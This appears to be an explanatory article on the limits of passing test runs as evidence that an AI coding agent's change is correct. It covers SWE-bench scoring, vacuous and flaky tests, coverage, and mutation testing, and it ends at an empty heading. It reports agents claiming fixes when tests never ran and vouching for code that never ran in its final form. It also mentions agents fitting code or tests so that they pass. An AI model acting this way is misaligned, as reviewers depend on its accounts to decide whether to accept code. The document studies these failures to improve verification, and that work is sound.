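# What passing tests can and cannot establish about an AI agent's code change

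## What a passing test run is and what people conclude from it

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open a program's files, change them and run commands. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a reported fault, and the agent returns a set of edits, which programmers call a change or a patch. Before returning the edits, the agent usually runs the project's tests, and it usually tells the person the results. Tests are small programs that run parts of the larger one and compare the results with expected ones. For anyone who has not read the edits line by line, the agent's report that the tests pass may be the main reason to accept them.

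That statement describes something that already happened on one computer. People tend to conclude from it that the change is correct and safe to use, which is a claim about what the program will do later, often with inputs nobody has tried. This conclusion depends on several further premises, and a change can pass its tests while any one of them is false.

### How a coding agent works

Programmers keep a program in a repository, a folder of files and their edit history. The model cannot access that folder directly. It writes a request for an action, a surrounding layer of software carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model as text. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this layer the harness, which includes the tools, the isolated environment where code runs, memory, permissions and feedback channels.

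An agent can have very few possible actions. The agent in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) has six: list a folder, search, read a range of lines, replace one piece of text with another, run the tests, and submit. Its harness blocks submission until the tests have run on the latest edits, because a result from before the last edit doesn't cover the final code. Other harnesses add different safeguards. The system in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), built at Princeton, shows the agent at most 100 lines of a file at a time and uses a syntax checker to reject any edit that would leave the file malformed.

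Commercial agents follow the same cycle with more tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases that repeat until the task is complete: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The company's developer documentation gives an example session that starts with a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file that handles logging in. The agent first runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and reruns the tests, and all three pass. It then closes with the message "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

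The second half of that message reports what the test program printed, while the first half is a conclusion. The conclusion may well be right, but it has different grounds from the report, and the message combines the two as people do when they talk about their own work.

Instructions and training both push agents to finish with passing tests. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) includes a prompt telling a simple agent to reproduce the problem where possible, change only the source code, leave the tests alone and run whatever tests it can see. According to *Introducing Codex*, OpenAI trained its Codex agent to "iteratively run tests until it receives a passing result". This is a sensible way to get working code, but the final pass comes from the same tests the agent used to guide its work, so it is weaker evidence than a pass on tests that played no part in it.

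### Tests, suites and regressions

*Anatomy of a test*, a page in the documentation of the widely used Python testing tool pytest, divides a test into four steps: arrange, act, assert and cleanup. The test prepares the conditions, makes the program do one thing, compares the result with the expected one, and tidies up. It passes if the comparison, called the assertion, holds. Otherwise it fails, and pytest prints the mismatch.

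Take a small web application to which people upload files. An agent gets the task of adding a function that returns an uploaded file by name, and writes this:

```python
def get_upload(name):
    path = UPLOAD_DIR + "/" + name
    if not os.path.exists(path):
        return None
    return open(path, "rb").read()
```

The function joins the location of the uploads folder to the name it receives. If nothing exists at that location it returns `None`, Python's word for "no value", and otherwise it returns the contents of the file. Three tests go with it. A set-up step puts two files in the folder, report.pdf and photo.jpg, and then the tests run:

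```python
def test_report():
    assert get_upload("report.pdf") == REPORT_CONTENTS

def test_photo():
    assert get_upload("photo.jpg") == PHOTO_CONTENTS

def test_missing():
    assert get_upload("nosuch.txt") is None
```

Two of the tests request files that exist, and one requests a file that does not. All three pass, and the agent reports that the download function works.

Tests that run together form a test suite. A passing run is one execution of a chosen set of tests on one state of the code in which no test fails. On most shared projects, a server also runs the suite automatically each time someone proposes a change, and shows the result next to the proposal. Programmers call this continuous integration, or CI. The green tick it produces marks another passing run, on a different machine from the one where the change was written.

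A regression is something that used to work until a change broke it, and a regression test is one kept in the suite to catch regressions. Many were first written to check a particular fix. After someone reported a fault, whoever fixed it also wrote a test that would have caught it, so an old suite is partly a record of past faults.

A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. If the tests and the environment stay the same and only the code change differs between the two runs, then the change explains the new result. A test that passed all along can't show this. But a test can also be recorded as not passing on the old code merely because it could not run there, for instance because it calls a function that does not exist yet. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes a system for building test-based benchmarks automatically, calls these cases error2pass and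 advises against building benchmark tasks from them. The three download tests are error2pass cases because they call `get_upload`, which did not exist before the agent's change, so their earlier failure doesn't show whether the old program had a fault.

### How SWE-bench turns tests into a score

Researchers compare coding agents mostly by giving them tasks and running tests on the code they return. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) established this approach with *SWE-bench*, a benchmark built from real repairs to 12 popular Python projects. They started from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a project, and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after the developers' own fix and kept only the candidates where at least one test went from failing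 to passing. They also dropped candidates whose run before the fix showed errors typical of missing names, since an agent cannot guess what the developers would call a new function. This left 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the tests that will decide its score, so these are called held-out tests. To score the agent's patch, a script resets the repository to its original state, sets up the matching environment and installs the project. It adds the developers' tests and then the patch, and if the patch does not apply, it tries once to repair the formatting. It then runs the tests and compares the results with a list of fail-to-pass tests and a list of pass-to-pass tests. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the developers' fix, and they serve as regression tests. The task counts as resolved only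 if the output shows that every test on both lists passed. A test that is missing from the output counts as a failure.

This rule is strict about incomplete fixes. As *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out, a patch that repairs most of the problem gets the same zero as one that repairs nothing. SWE-bench's procedure is also more careful than an agent's own test run, because only the patch carries over from the agent's workspace into a clean environment. An agent's claim that "the tests pass" at the end of a session and a "resolved" result on SWE-bench both report passing runs, but of different tests on differently prepared copies of the code.

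The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, for a codebase of roughly 400,000 lines. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that scoring runs only the tests in files that the developers' own test changes modified, so most of a project's suite may not run.

The benchmark's own literature shows what people conclude from a passing run. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for clear issue descriptions and fair tests. It tells general readers, without qualification, that if the fail-to-pass tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue", and that if the pass-to-pass tests pass, the edit has not broken unrelated parts of the code. This is fine as a definition of the score but too strong as a claim about software. Brand and Denain point out that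 a patch can pass the provided tests and still introduce faults that no test catches, so the scores may be too high. Researchers have to measure how often tests let a wrong change through, because the scoring rule alone cannot establish it.

### What a passing run records

A passing run records that a particular set of tests reported no failures on one state of the code in one environment. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated user edits the code while the agent works, counts a task as resolved if *V*(*R*) = 1, where *R* is the final state of the repository and *V* is the verifier, meaning the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass suites together. This result covers only that repository state and the inputs those tests supply. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) ties the verdict more specifically to the version of the code, the version of the verifier and the environment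 used for the run. If any of these changes, the verdict no longer describes the new situation, although it may still be a fair guide to it.

A passing test run shows only that the program satisfied the assertions in the cases tested, but this is useful because it rules out some faulty versions of the code. OpenAI's post gives an example from sympy, a Python library for algebra, in which a function crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1). The fail-to-pass test gives the function that expression and asserts that it returns the right formula. A pass therefore rules out any version that still crashes on that input or returns a wrong formula for it.

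The regression tests do the same for older faults. If developers added a test for each fault they fixed, a passing run of the full suite is good evidence that none of those faults has come back in the form its test caught. This matters especially with an agent, because it can edit many files in a few minutes and a reviewer may not remember why some odd-looking line was there.

For the download function, the run shows that `get_upload` returned the right contents for report.pdf and photo.jpg and `None` for nosuch.txt on the test machine. Reporting that "the download function works" makes a claim about every name anyone will ever send it.

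### From "the tests pass" to "the change is correct and safe"

A change is correct if the changed program does what the person who asked for the change wanted, on all the inputs that matter. The statement of what the program should do is its specification, and often nobody has written it down in full. A change is safe if running it causes no unacceptable harm, including harm that an attacker provokes. To conclude from a passing run that a change is both correct and safe, one has to accept something like the following.

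1. **The intended tests ran as far as their assertions.** "No failure" is also what a test reports if the tool skipped it or if it never reached its comparison.
2. **They exercise every behaviour that the change can affect.** This includes behaviour in parts of the program that the agent did not edit but that depend on the parts it did.
3. **They expect what the person wanted.** Somebody chose the expected values, and that person or agent may have misunderstood the task. Whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is right has the name test oracle, and in most suites the oracle is simply the set of values in the assertions.
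4. **Nobody fitted the code or the tests to produce the pass.** An agent can shape code around the particular cases in the tests, or adjust the tests until they agree with the code.
5. **The code that will run is in the state that the tests ran on.** The state includes more than the source files: settings, data and the versions of other people's software also affect what a program does.
6. **What the person wanted includes what safety requires.** A program can meet every wish its owner had in mind and still do damage that the owner never thought about.

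If all six hold, the conclusion follows. The first three imply that the tested code is correct, the fifth extends this to the code people will use, and the sixth extends it from correctness to safety.

The premise about fitting matters because hardly any suite comes close to testing every behaviour that a change can affect. If a suite did, and expected the right result each time, it would not matter how the code came to pass. The download function accepts any name, and its three tests try only three. In practice, people treat the tested cases as a sample and suppose that the untested ones will behave alike. That is often reasonable when somebody wrote the code to solve the general problem and it then passed the tests, but much less so when the code was shaped to the tested cases, since success on them is then no guide to the rest.

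The premises also need different kinds of checks. A good log can show which tests ran and on which version of the code, but no log can show that the expected values were what the person who gave the agent its task wanted, or that this person's wishes included everything safety needs. To check those premises, somebody has to compare the tests with a purpose that the person may never have stated.

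## Whether the intended tests ran at all

The premise that the intended tests ran and reached their assertions is the easiest of the six to check, because the test tool's output usually shows whether they did. People and agents still misjudge this, mostly because they read only one signal, such as a green tick or the absence of an error message.

A test can pass, fail, be skipped or have an unknown outcome. It fails if an assertion does not hold or the code under test crashes. The test tool skips any test that someone has set to be left out, either always or under some condition such as a missing database. The outcome is unknown if the run broke before the test exercised the program. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), a study of how coding agents interpret the results of their checks, records an error before the selected test begins as UNKNOWN rather than as a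 failure.

Suppose the set-up step for the three download tests cannot write to the uploads folder. Pytest then reports three errors, which don't show whether `get_upload` works. Counting them as failures would blame code that was never tested. A similar mistake occurred in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), whose harness called every test function without arguments. This affected 282 of the 323 tests it had counted as invalid. Counting a test as a pass when it was skipped or its result is unknown is more dangerous, because then nobody looks for the problem.

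### Green runs that check nothing

When a command finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and by convention zero means success. Harnesses and CI servers often rely on that number to decide whether a run was green. Pytest returns a non-zero code if it finds no tests, but the shell, the program that carries out typed commands, can lose it:

```
pytest tests/uploads | tail -5
```

The vertical bar passes pytest's output to `tail`, which prints the last five lines. By default the shell then returns the exit code of `tail`, which succeeds even if the tests fail. Writing `pytest tests/uploads; echo finished` has the same effect.

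*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this from pyflow, a tool that analyses Python programs. The pyflow developers had moved a test folder in July 2026 but left the old location in the project's instructions for agents. The researchers planted small bugs and had two models fix them. In 78 of 80 runs, the agent followed the outdated instruction. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the fix ran no tests, but the shell reported success because the agent had piped the output through `tail`.

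The damage was small. The output showed that no tests had run, and the agents recovered within a few steps and fixed the bug in nearly every run. None of them corrected the instruction, though, so the next agent would encounter it too. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest using the shell setting `pipefail`, which makes a chain of commands fail if any part fails, and treating "no tests ran" as a failure. They did not evaluate either safeguard.

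Recovery can take much longer when a command fails without printing anything. In a case from *Failure as a Process* (2026), an agent tried to move into the repository folder, got no output, assumed the command had worked and started building a website in the wrong place. Nothing revealed the mistake for the next 17 steps. Gao also found that a published helper script for agents could report that all tests were clean when npm, which it needed to run them, was missing.

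Filters and skips can also produce green results, but the output shows that some tests didn't run. The command `pytest -k report` selects tests by name, and on the download tests it would give "1 passed, 2 deselected". Filtering is useful while debugging, but the agent has to remove the filter before the final run. Conditional skips are easier to overlook because they happen automatically. If a project skips its database tests on machines without a database, it will probably skip them in an agent's isolated environment too, and the run will still be green.

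The solution is to compare the tests that ran with the tests that should have run. SWE-bench does this by counting a test missing from the output as a failure. *EnvPilot* (2026), which evaluates agents that set up software environments, fails any run that finds no tests, crashes, or stops before the final tally. In Vercel's *Package the proof*, a lesson in a course on building agents, the agent reports the exact command, its exit code and the test tool's summary, because a run that found no tests could still return an exit code of zero.

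### When a change breaks its own checking

A test tool sometimes depends on the code under test. Django, a Python framework for building websites, starts its tests through some of the same functions that its users call. The pytest project uses pytest to test pytest. In either project, a bad edit can prevent the tests from starting.

Gao examined 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks by two fairly small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2 24B. Each task had two named checks. An attempt counted as a supported completion only if the model had edited the code, declared the work finished and got both checks to pass on the exact final version, and both checks passed again afterwards. The study used tasks where the link between code and checking mattered, so it does not estimate how common the problem is.

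In one Django task, Devstral edited the function `call_command` and used a name that the file had not imported. Django's test runner calls that function before it runs any selected test, so the error stopped the tests from starting and both checks came back unknown. Devstral still claimed to have fixed the issue. Three attempts by Qwen on the same issue also prevented the tests from running, but none ended with a claim of a fix.

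To resolve the unknown results, Gao reran the tests using the original function during start-up, then restored each edited version before the tests began. All four versions failed both checks. A pass would have been weaker evidence than an ordinary pass, because start-up had not used the edited version. Gao confirmed this by constructing a fault that affected only start-up. The checks passed with the original function substituted during start-up, although the program could not start its tests normally.

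The pytest case began with an issue about the `EncodedFile` object. Qwen's edit also deleted the return value of a neighbouring function that pytest runs at start-up. Pytest then could not start, so all four final checks came back unknown. In this case, Qwen did not claim to have finished. Gao undid each part of the edit separately. With the return value restored, pytest started and the three control checks passed, but the check for the requested fix failed. The fault was still there, and the start-up failure had hidden it. When Gao undid only the other part, pytest still did not start.

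Both obstructions produced ordinary error messages showing that the tests had not run. A change to the test configuration may give no such warning. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) note in *Bounded Loops* that adding or altering files such as `conftest.py` or `pytest.ini` can change which tests pytest collects, and so produce a pass without any edit to the tests themselves. Their harness therefore treats such changes as tampering.

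### How models report what ran

An agent that has the right test output must still describe it accurately. Gao tested this separately from repair by giving models archived records of test runs, then scoring the verdict, the facts each model reported, and whether its claim stayed within what the record supported. One experiment produced 128 outputs from 16 checks and two models, with the record complete or missing and the issue text shown or withheld.

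The models delivered a verdict in 122 of 128 outputs, and every verdict was correct. But 16 of those 122 outputs misreported facts, and another 11 had the facts right but claimed more than the run supported. The other 95 had the facts right and kept to the permitted scope. Checking only the verdicts would have missed these errors, which appeared in more than a fifth of the delivered outputs.

Models can also be too cautious. In one condition of another experiment, Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses. It gave the right verdict in 32 of those 40 and wrongly declined to give one in the other eight.

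These rates shouldn't be applied to the strongest current models. The experiments reuse a small number of checks, and Gao has not yet released the archive. But stronger models do make unsupported reports. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, found six unsupported final reports on tasks that required building an agent from scratch. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form, and one of those four reports came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

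It helps to let the agent say that it doesn't know. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) instructs a reviewing agent to give a separate verdict, "unverified", when the decisive check cannot run, and to say what was missing.

### Vacuous tests

A test can run to its last line and still compare nothing. Here is a fourth test for the download function, where `ORIGINALS` holds the correct contents of each file:

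```python
def test_every_upload():
    for name in os.listdir(UPLOAD_DIR):
        assert get_upload(name) == ORIGINALS[name]
```

A test might loop through the files in an uploads folder and check the contents of each one. If a mistake in the set-up step puts the files somewhere else, the folder is empty, the loop runs zero times and the test passes. Programmers call such a pass vacuous, because it is trivially true that every file in an empty folder has the correct contents. Asserting before the loop that the folder holds the expected two files would make the test fail instead.

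Bhardwaj and colleagues give a worse example, a check that an account ledger balances. An empty ledger balances, so an agent could pass the check by deleting every entry. The check had shipped in three releases before anyone noticed this flaw.

They then searched the tests of their own system for assertions that depended on a collection nobody had shown to be non-empty. They found 14 among 2,811 test functions in 222 files. Several of these were security tests, including one checking that no tool accepts a file path. When the researchers stopped the system from registering any tools, three of the security tests still passed, because with no tools registered, none could accept a file path.

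Fourteen in 2,811 is about 0.5%, but this isn't a general rate, because it comes from a single project whose developers were alert to the problem, and the search covered only one kind of vacuity. How the tests escaped notice is more informative. One author had written one of them that same day, after spending hours fixing the same defect elsewhere. The first version of the search tool missed a common form, in which the test collects violations in a list and asserts at the end that the list is empty.

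*ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild programs from scratch, flags tests with no assertions, tests whose error handling suppresses failures, tests whose only assertions are inside an `if` with no `else`, and tests that check only that the exit code is zero.

### Positive controls

A more general safeguard is to show that the test can fail. Experimenters call this a positive control, a case where the effect must appear if the method works. For a test, the control can be a deliberately faulty program that the test should reject, or a contrasting input that should give a different result. Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired search tool comes with a deliberately vacuous test that it must flag, so the control fails if somebody accidentally disables the search.

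Tests that check for the absence of something most need controls. The download test `test_missing` asserts that `get_upload("nosuch.txt")` returns `None`. A broken function that returns `None` for every name would also pass. The tests for report.pdf and photo.jpg are its controls because they show the function can return something else.

*Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea systematically to harnesses that models have written. One test concerns symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. The harness should refuse to follow a link out of the folder where the agent is allowed to work, so the test asserts that the outside file's text never reaches the model. A harness whose reading tool is completely broken also satisfies that assertion.

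One control opens the same link with a different tool that the restriction doesn't cover, and confirms that the outside file is readable. Another uses the reading tool on a link that stays inside the folder, and confirms that the text reaches the model. A harness's refusal counts only if it passes both controls. Of the benchmark's 328 test cases, 130 have at least one control, and a failed control turns a pass into a failure. That rule is reasonable for scoring, but for someone deciding whether to trust a harness, "unknown" would often be more accurate than "failed".

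For a bug fix, the old code can serve as a control, as it does with fail-to-pass tests. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) replayed the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol had run during 643 repair attempts on 110 tasks. Of the 2,548 passing checks that they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the buggy code, so they gave no evidence that the bug was gone, though some may still have shown that the edit broke nothing else. In 23.8% of the attempts without added feedback, the model submitted a patch when its only passing checks were ones that also passed on the buggy code.

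When Xu and Wu had the harness show the model its check's result on the old code, that share was 7.8 percentage points lower than with a general reminder to consider the evidence. They detected no change in how often the model repaired the bug.

### Flaky tests and reruns

Flaky tests can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Common causes include timing, random values, test order and files left over from earlier runs. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large projects to flakiness. Agents may be adding to the problem. *Beyond Test Presence*, a 2026 comparison of agent-written and human tests, found an average rate of suspected flakiness of 0.435 for the agents' tests against 0.301 for the humans', largely because of random values and careless use of files. Those figures are based on patterns in the code, which can suggest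 that a test is flaky but cannot confirm it.

The natural response to a suspicious failure is to run the test again. Suppose the code is broken and a flaky test nevertheless passes with probability *q* on each run. It fails with probability 1 − *q*, and if the runs are independent, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. The chance of at least one pass is whatever remains:

```
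P(at least one pass in k runs) = 1 - (1 - q)^k
```

If each run has a 20% chance (*q*) of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 67% in five runs and 89% in ten.

How strongly a pass supports the code therefore depends on how many times the agent ran the test. Suppose the test always passes on correct code and passes 20% of the time on broken code. A pass on a single run is five times as likely with correct code as with broken code. If the agent tries up to five times and reports only that the test passed, that report is just one and a half times as likely with correct code. If the agent reports every run, the extra runs make the evidence stronger. Broken code would pass all five runs only about 0.03% of the time, and a single failure would show that something is wrong with the code, the test or the environment.

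OpenAI trained Codex to run tests until they pass. This is ordinary repair if the agent edits the code between runs, but agents often rerun tests without changing anything. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, examined 1,200 sessions and found repeated runs of the same tests on unchanged code in 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the model and harness. The common reasons were unfamiliarity with the project's test tool, lost or truncated output, and repeating the same steps without making progress. In one session, Claude Code ran the same test eight times and kept getting the same error. The study was about wasted money, so its figures show how often a rerun could have produced a lucky pass, but not how often agents reported one.

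The formula also assumes that runs are independent. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) warns that the calculation is invalid if they are not, and that failure rates can drift as conditions change. If a test's result depends on how busy the machine is, five runs within a minute may give little more information than one. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) ran 137 tests that an earlier study had identified as flaky 100 times each. Only 49 both passed and failed. Also running the tests with the machine under load raised the total to 62. The other 75 never changed their result, so even many consecutive passes on one machine are weak evidence that a test is stable.

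## Completeness: how much behaviour a finite test suite can cover

The second premise is that the tests exercise every behaviour the change can affect. A suite that did so would be complete, meaning that every wrong version of the program would fail at least one test.

The number of tests in a suite doesn't determine whether it is complete. A thousand tests of `get_upload` that all request PDF files can all miss the same fault, while two tests are enough for a function whose result depends only on a single true-or-false input. High coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, doesn't guarantee completeness either. Coverage can reach 100% while a fault remains, because running a line with one value shows little about what the line does with another.

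### Counting the inputs

The direct way to build a complete suite is to test every input. A 32-bit integer, a common type in programs, has 2^32 possible values (about 4.3 billion), so a function of two such integers has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests a second, running them all would take about 585 years. `get_upload` has even more cases to test, because it accepts text of almost any length and its answer also depends on which files are in the folder.

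Dijkstra (1970) made this argument in *Notes on Structured Programming* about a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A machine that does a billion a second would now finish in about seven months. But each extra bit in both numbers quadruples the work, so testing 32-bit multiplication at the same speed would take 585 years.

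Dijkstra argued that all those multiplications matter, even though the circuit will perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, because nobody knows in advance which ones. A programmer who writes "the product of a and b" relies on the circuit to be correct for whatever a and b turn out to be, and anyone who calls `get_upload` relies on that function in the same way.

People usually quote Dijkstra's remark that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence" without its condition, which is that the tester treats the program as a black box and looks only at its inputs and outputs. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra explains that someone who studies the program's internal structure may be able to show that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. Only those cases then need testing, and with a formal proof, none do.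 The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds that even black-box tests can show the absence of bugs for a function with few enough inputs to try them all, and for the particular inputs tested.

Dijkstra also argued that we need more than moderate confidence in each part of a program. If a program has *N* parts and each is correct with probability *p*, the probability that the whole program is correct is roughly *p*^*N*. For a hundred parts at 99% each, that is only about 37%.

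### What coverage measures

Programmers can't test everything, so they need a way to tell whether they have tested enough. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, defines the usual measures. Statement coverage is the percentage of a program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the percentage of possible jumps between points in the program, such as the two ways out of an `if`, that the tests take.

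Suppose the upload site charges 5 for a file over 100 MB and takes 2 off the fee for members, and no fee may fall below zero. An agent writes this function and two tests:

```python
def upload_fee(size_mb, is_member):
    fee = 0
    if size_mb > 100:
        fee = 5
    if is_member:
        fee = fee - 2
    return fee

def test_large_member():
    assert upload_fee(200, True) == 3

def test_small_guest():
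    assert upload_fee(50, False) == 0
```

The first test makes both conditions true and the second makes both false, so together they reach 100% statement and branch coverage. Both tests pass, but a member who uploads a 50 MB file gets a fee of −2, which means the site owes the member money.

Path coverage, which requires a test for every route through the function, would have exposed this. The function has four routes, and the bug is on one that neither test covers. But the number of routes doubles with each independent condition, so 30 conditions give more than a billion, and a loop can make the number infinite.

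Testing each route once isn't enough either. If someone fixes the negative fee but types 150 where the function should say 100, tests with files of 200 MB and 50 MB would still pass on every route, but a guest with a 120 MB file would pay nothing. *Program Testing Complexity and Test Criteria* (1980) reports that even for very restricted classes of programs, covering every statement, branch and path falls well short of guaranteeing that no errors remain.

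These measures also can't detect missing code, because they assess tests only against the program as written. `upload_fee` lacks a line that stops the fee falling below zero, and a coverage tool can't report a missing line as untested. A coding agent that overlooks a requirement can therefore produce a change with perfect coverage. Zhu and colleagues contrast such measures with ones based on the specification, which call for a test of each stated requirement. A suite built that way would check that the fee never falls below zero.

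### From a fault to a failed assertion

A test detects a fault only if four things happen in order. The test must run the faulty code, that code must put a wrong value into the program's state, the wrong value must affect something the test can observe, and an assertion must check what it affected.

Add the missing lines to `upload_fee`, just before the `return`:

```python
    if fee < 0:
        fee = 0
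```

Now suppose the discount line contains `fee - 3` instead of `fee - 2`. A test with a guest never runs that line. A test with a member and a 50 MB file runs it and makes the fee −3 instead of −2, but the new lines turn both values into 0. With a member and a 200 MB file, the function returns 2 instead of 3, but a test that asserts only that the fee is not negative will still pass.

Other faults stop at the second step. If someone types `>=` instead of `>` in the size check, the comparison is still correct for every size except 100.

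Coverage tools record only whether the code ran. If somebody deleted every assertion from a suite, its coverage would stay the same.

A real repair can pass its test without doing what was asked. In one Django task from Gao's study, an explicit call to `flush` was supposed to push waiting output to the underlying stream. The test checked only that something had flushed the stream at some point. Qwen's patch flushed it on every write, so the test passed even though calling `flush` still did nothing.

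Some behaviour does not show up in anything the tests check. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026), a report on agents that rebuild web applications, points out that neither assertions about a page's text nor single screenshots can represent an animation. However capable its model, an agent could leave out every animation and still pass such tests.

### Could a better rule for choosing tests prove correctness?

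Branch coverage is a rule for choosing tests, but different tests that satisfy it can give different results. For the first version of `upload_fee`, testing a large file from a member and a small file from a guest satisfies the rule, and both tests pass. Testing a large file from a guest and a small file from a member also satisfies it, but the second test fails.

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart asked what a rule for choosing tests would need for a pass to prove a program correct. They answered that it must be both reliable and valid. As Zhu and colleagues define these terms, a rule is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict on the program. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies the rule reveals that error.

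If a rule for choosing tests is both valid and reliable, one passing test set that satisfies it is enough to show that the program has no errors. Suppose the program did have an error. By validity, some test set that satisfies the rule would fail. By reliability, every such set would then fail, which contradicts the fact that one passed.

The theorem shows that testing can in principle establish the absence of errors, but someone must first analyse the program and its specification to show that the rule is reliable for that program. Dijkstra set a similar condition, that the tester look inside the black box.

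There is no general method for that analysis either. Zhu and colleagues recount that Howden showed in 1976 that no computable rule has both properties for all programs. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Take any program *M* and write a function *f*(*n*) that runs *M* for *n* steps and returns 1 if *M* has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose the specification requires *f* to always return 0, so that *f* is correct exactly when *M* never stops. A procedure that produced a finite, conclusive test set for *f* would settle whether *M* ever stops, because running the tests would show whether *f* is correct. No procedure can settle that for every *M*, so none can produce such test sets for every program.

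For any single program, though, a conclusive test set exists. If the program is wrong, one input on which it fails is enough, and if it is correct, any test set gives the right verdict. The difficulty is finding a conclusive set without already knowing whether the program is correct.

Another objection, which Weyuker and Ostrand raised in 1980, is that every rule is either reliable or valid for any given program. If a rule cannot reveal some error, a faulty program may pass every test set that satisfies the rule, and the rule then counts as reliable because the results agree. Reliability alone is therefore worth little. Both properties also depend on which errors the program contains, which is what the tester is trying to find out.

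### When a finite suite can be complete

A finite test suite can be complete if prior knowledge limits what the program might do. For example, if it is known for certain that a function computes the fee for a file as a fixed charge plus a rate per megabyte, passing tests at two different sizes confirms both numbers, so the function must be right at every size.

*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that a finite set of tests is enough to show that a program is correct if the program and the correct version both belong to a known finite set of programs. This is because each wrong program in the set differs from the correct one on at least one input, which can be used as a test. The expected number of tests needed is at most the logarithm of the number of candidate programs, or about 20 for a million candidates if the logarithm is base 2.

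A more practical result concerns finite-state machines, systems in which the current state and the next input alone determine the output and the next state. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gives the example of a design that reads characters and prints only the comments, which start with `/*` and end with `*/`. The design has four states and distinguishes three kinds of character.

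His method starts with an estimate of the largest number of states the correct design could have. For every state and input, the tester builds a sequence that brings the machine to that state and applies that input. The tester extends each sequence with inputs that tell the states apart by their outputs, which reveals whether the machine has moved to the right state. The tester then compares all the responses with the specification.

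If the correct comment printer has at most four states, this takes no more than 26 sequences, none longer than five characters. Allowing for one extra state raises the maximum to 104 sequences, and allowing for two raises it to 338.

Branch coverage does not require the added inputs. Chow describes a machine that gives the right output on one transition but moves to the wrong state. The mistake appears only on later inputs, and a test set can cover every branch without including them.

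The guarantee covers the order in which the system carries out its operations, but not whether each operation works. It also depends on the estimate of the number of states, which Chow leaves to human judgement. A coding agent's change to a large program seldom comes with any such limit on its possible faults.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing gets around this by making a finite set of wrong versions on purpose. A tool copies the program many times and puts one small fault into each copy, for instance by changing a plus sign to a minus. Each faulty copy is a mutant. The tool runs the suite on every mutant, and if a test fails, the suite has killed it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can kill them. These are equivalent mutants, and the score leaves them out:

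```
mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants - equivalent mutants)
```

Take the repaired `upload_fee` and three tests: a member with 200 MB should pay 3, a guest with 50 MB should pay 0, and a member with 50 MB should pay 0. Here are four mutants:

| Original code | Mutant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `fee - 2` | `fee + 2` | Killed: the member with 200 MB pays 7 |
| `fee = 5` | `fee = 6` | Killed: the member with 200 MB pays 4 |
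| `size_mb > 100` | `size_mb >= 100` | Survives: it differs only at exactly 100 MB |
| `fee < 0` | `fee <= 0` | Equivalent: it replaces a fee of 0 with 0 |

The suite kills two of the three mutants that count, for a score of 67%. A fourth test, which checks that a guest with a file of exactly 100 MB pays nothing, kills the surviving mutant and raises the score to 100%. Writing that test also makes somebody decide whether a 100 MB file should be free, a question about the specification that measuring coverage would never have revealed.

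Equivalent mutants are the main practical problem. No procedure can recognise all of them, because that would require deciding whether two programs always behave alike, which is impossible in general for the same reason that underlies Howden's result. A reviewer therefore has to judge which surviving mutants are equivalent. Counting an equivalent mutant as a real one makes the suite look worse than it is, and in the example would keep the score from ever exceeding 75%. Dismissing a real mutant as equivalent makes the suite look better than it is and leaves a gap in the tests that the reviewer had a chance to notice.

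A score of 100% means the suite is complete with respect to those mutants. If the site should also reject files above 1,000 MB and the agent left out that rule, no mutant will represent the mistake, because the tool alters only existing code. Using the score to predict whether the suite will catch real faults therefore assumes that tests able to detect small planted faults will also detect real ones.

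### What the scores predict

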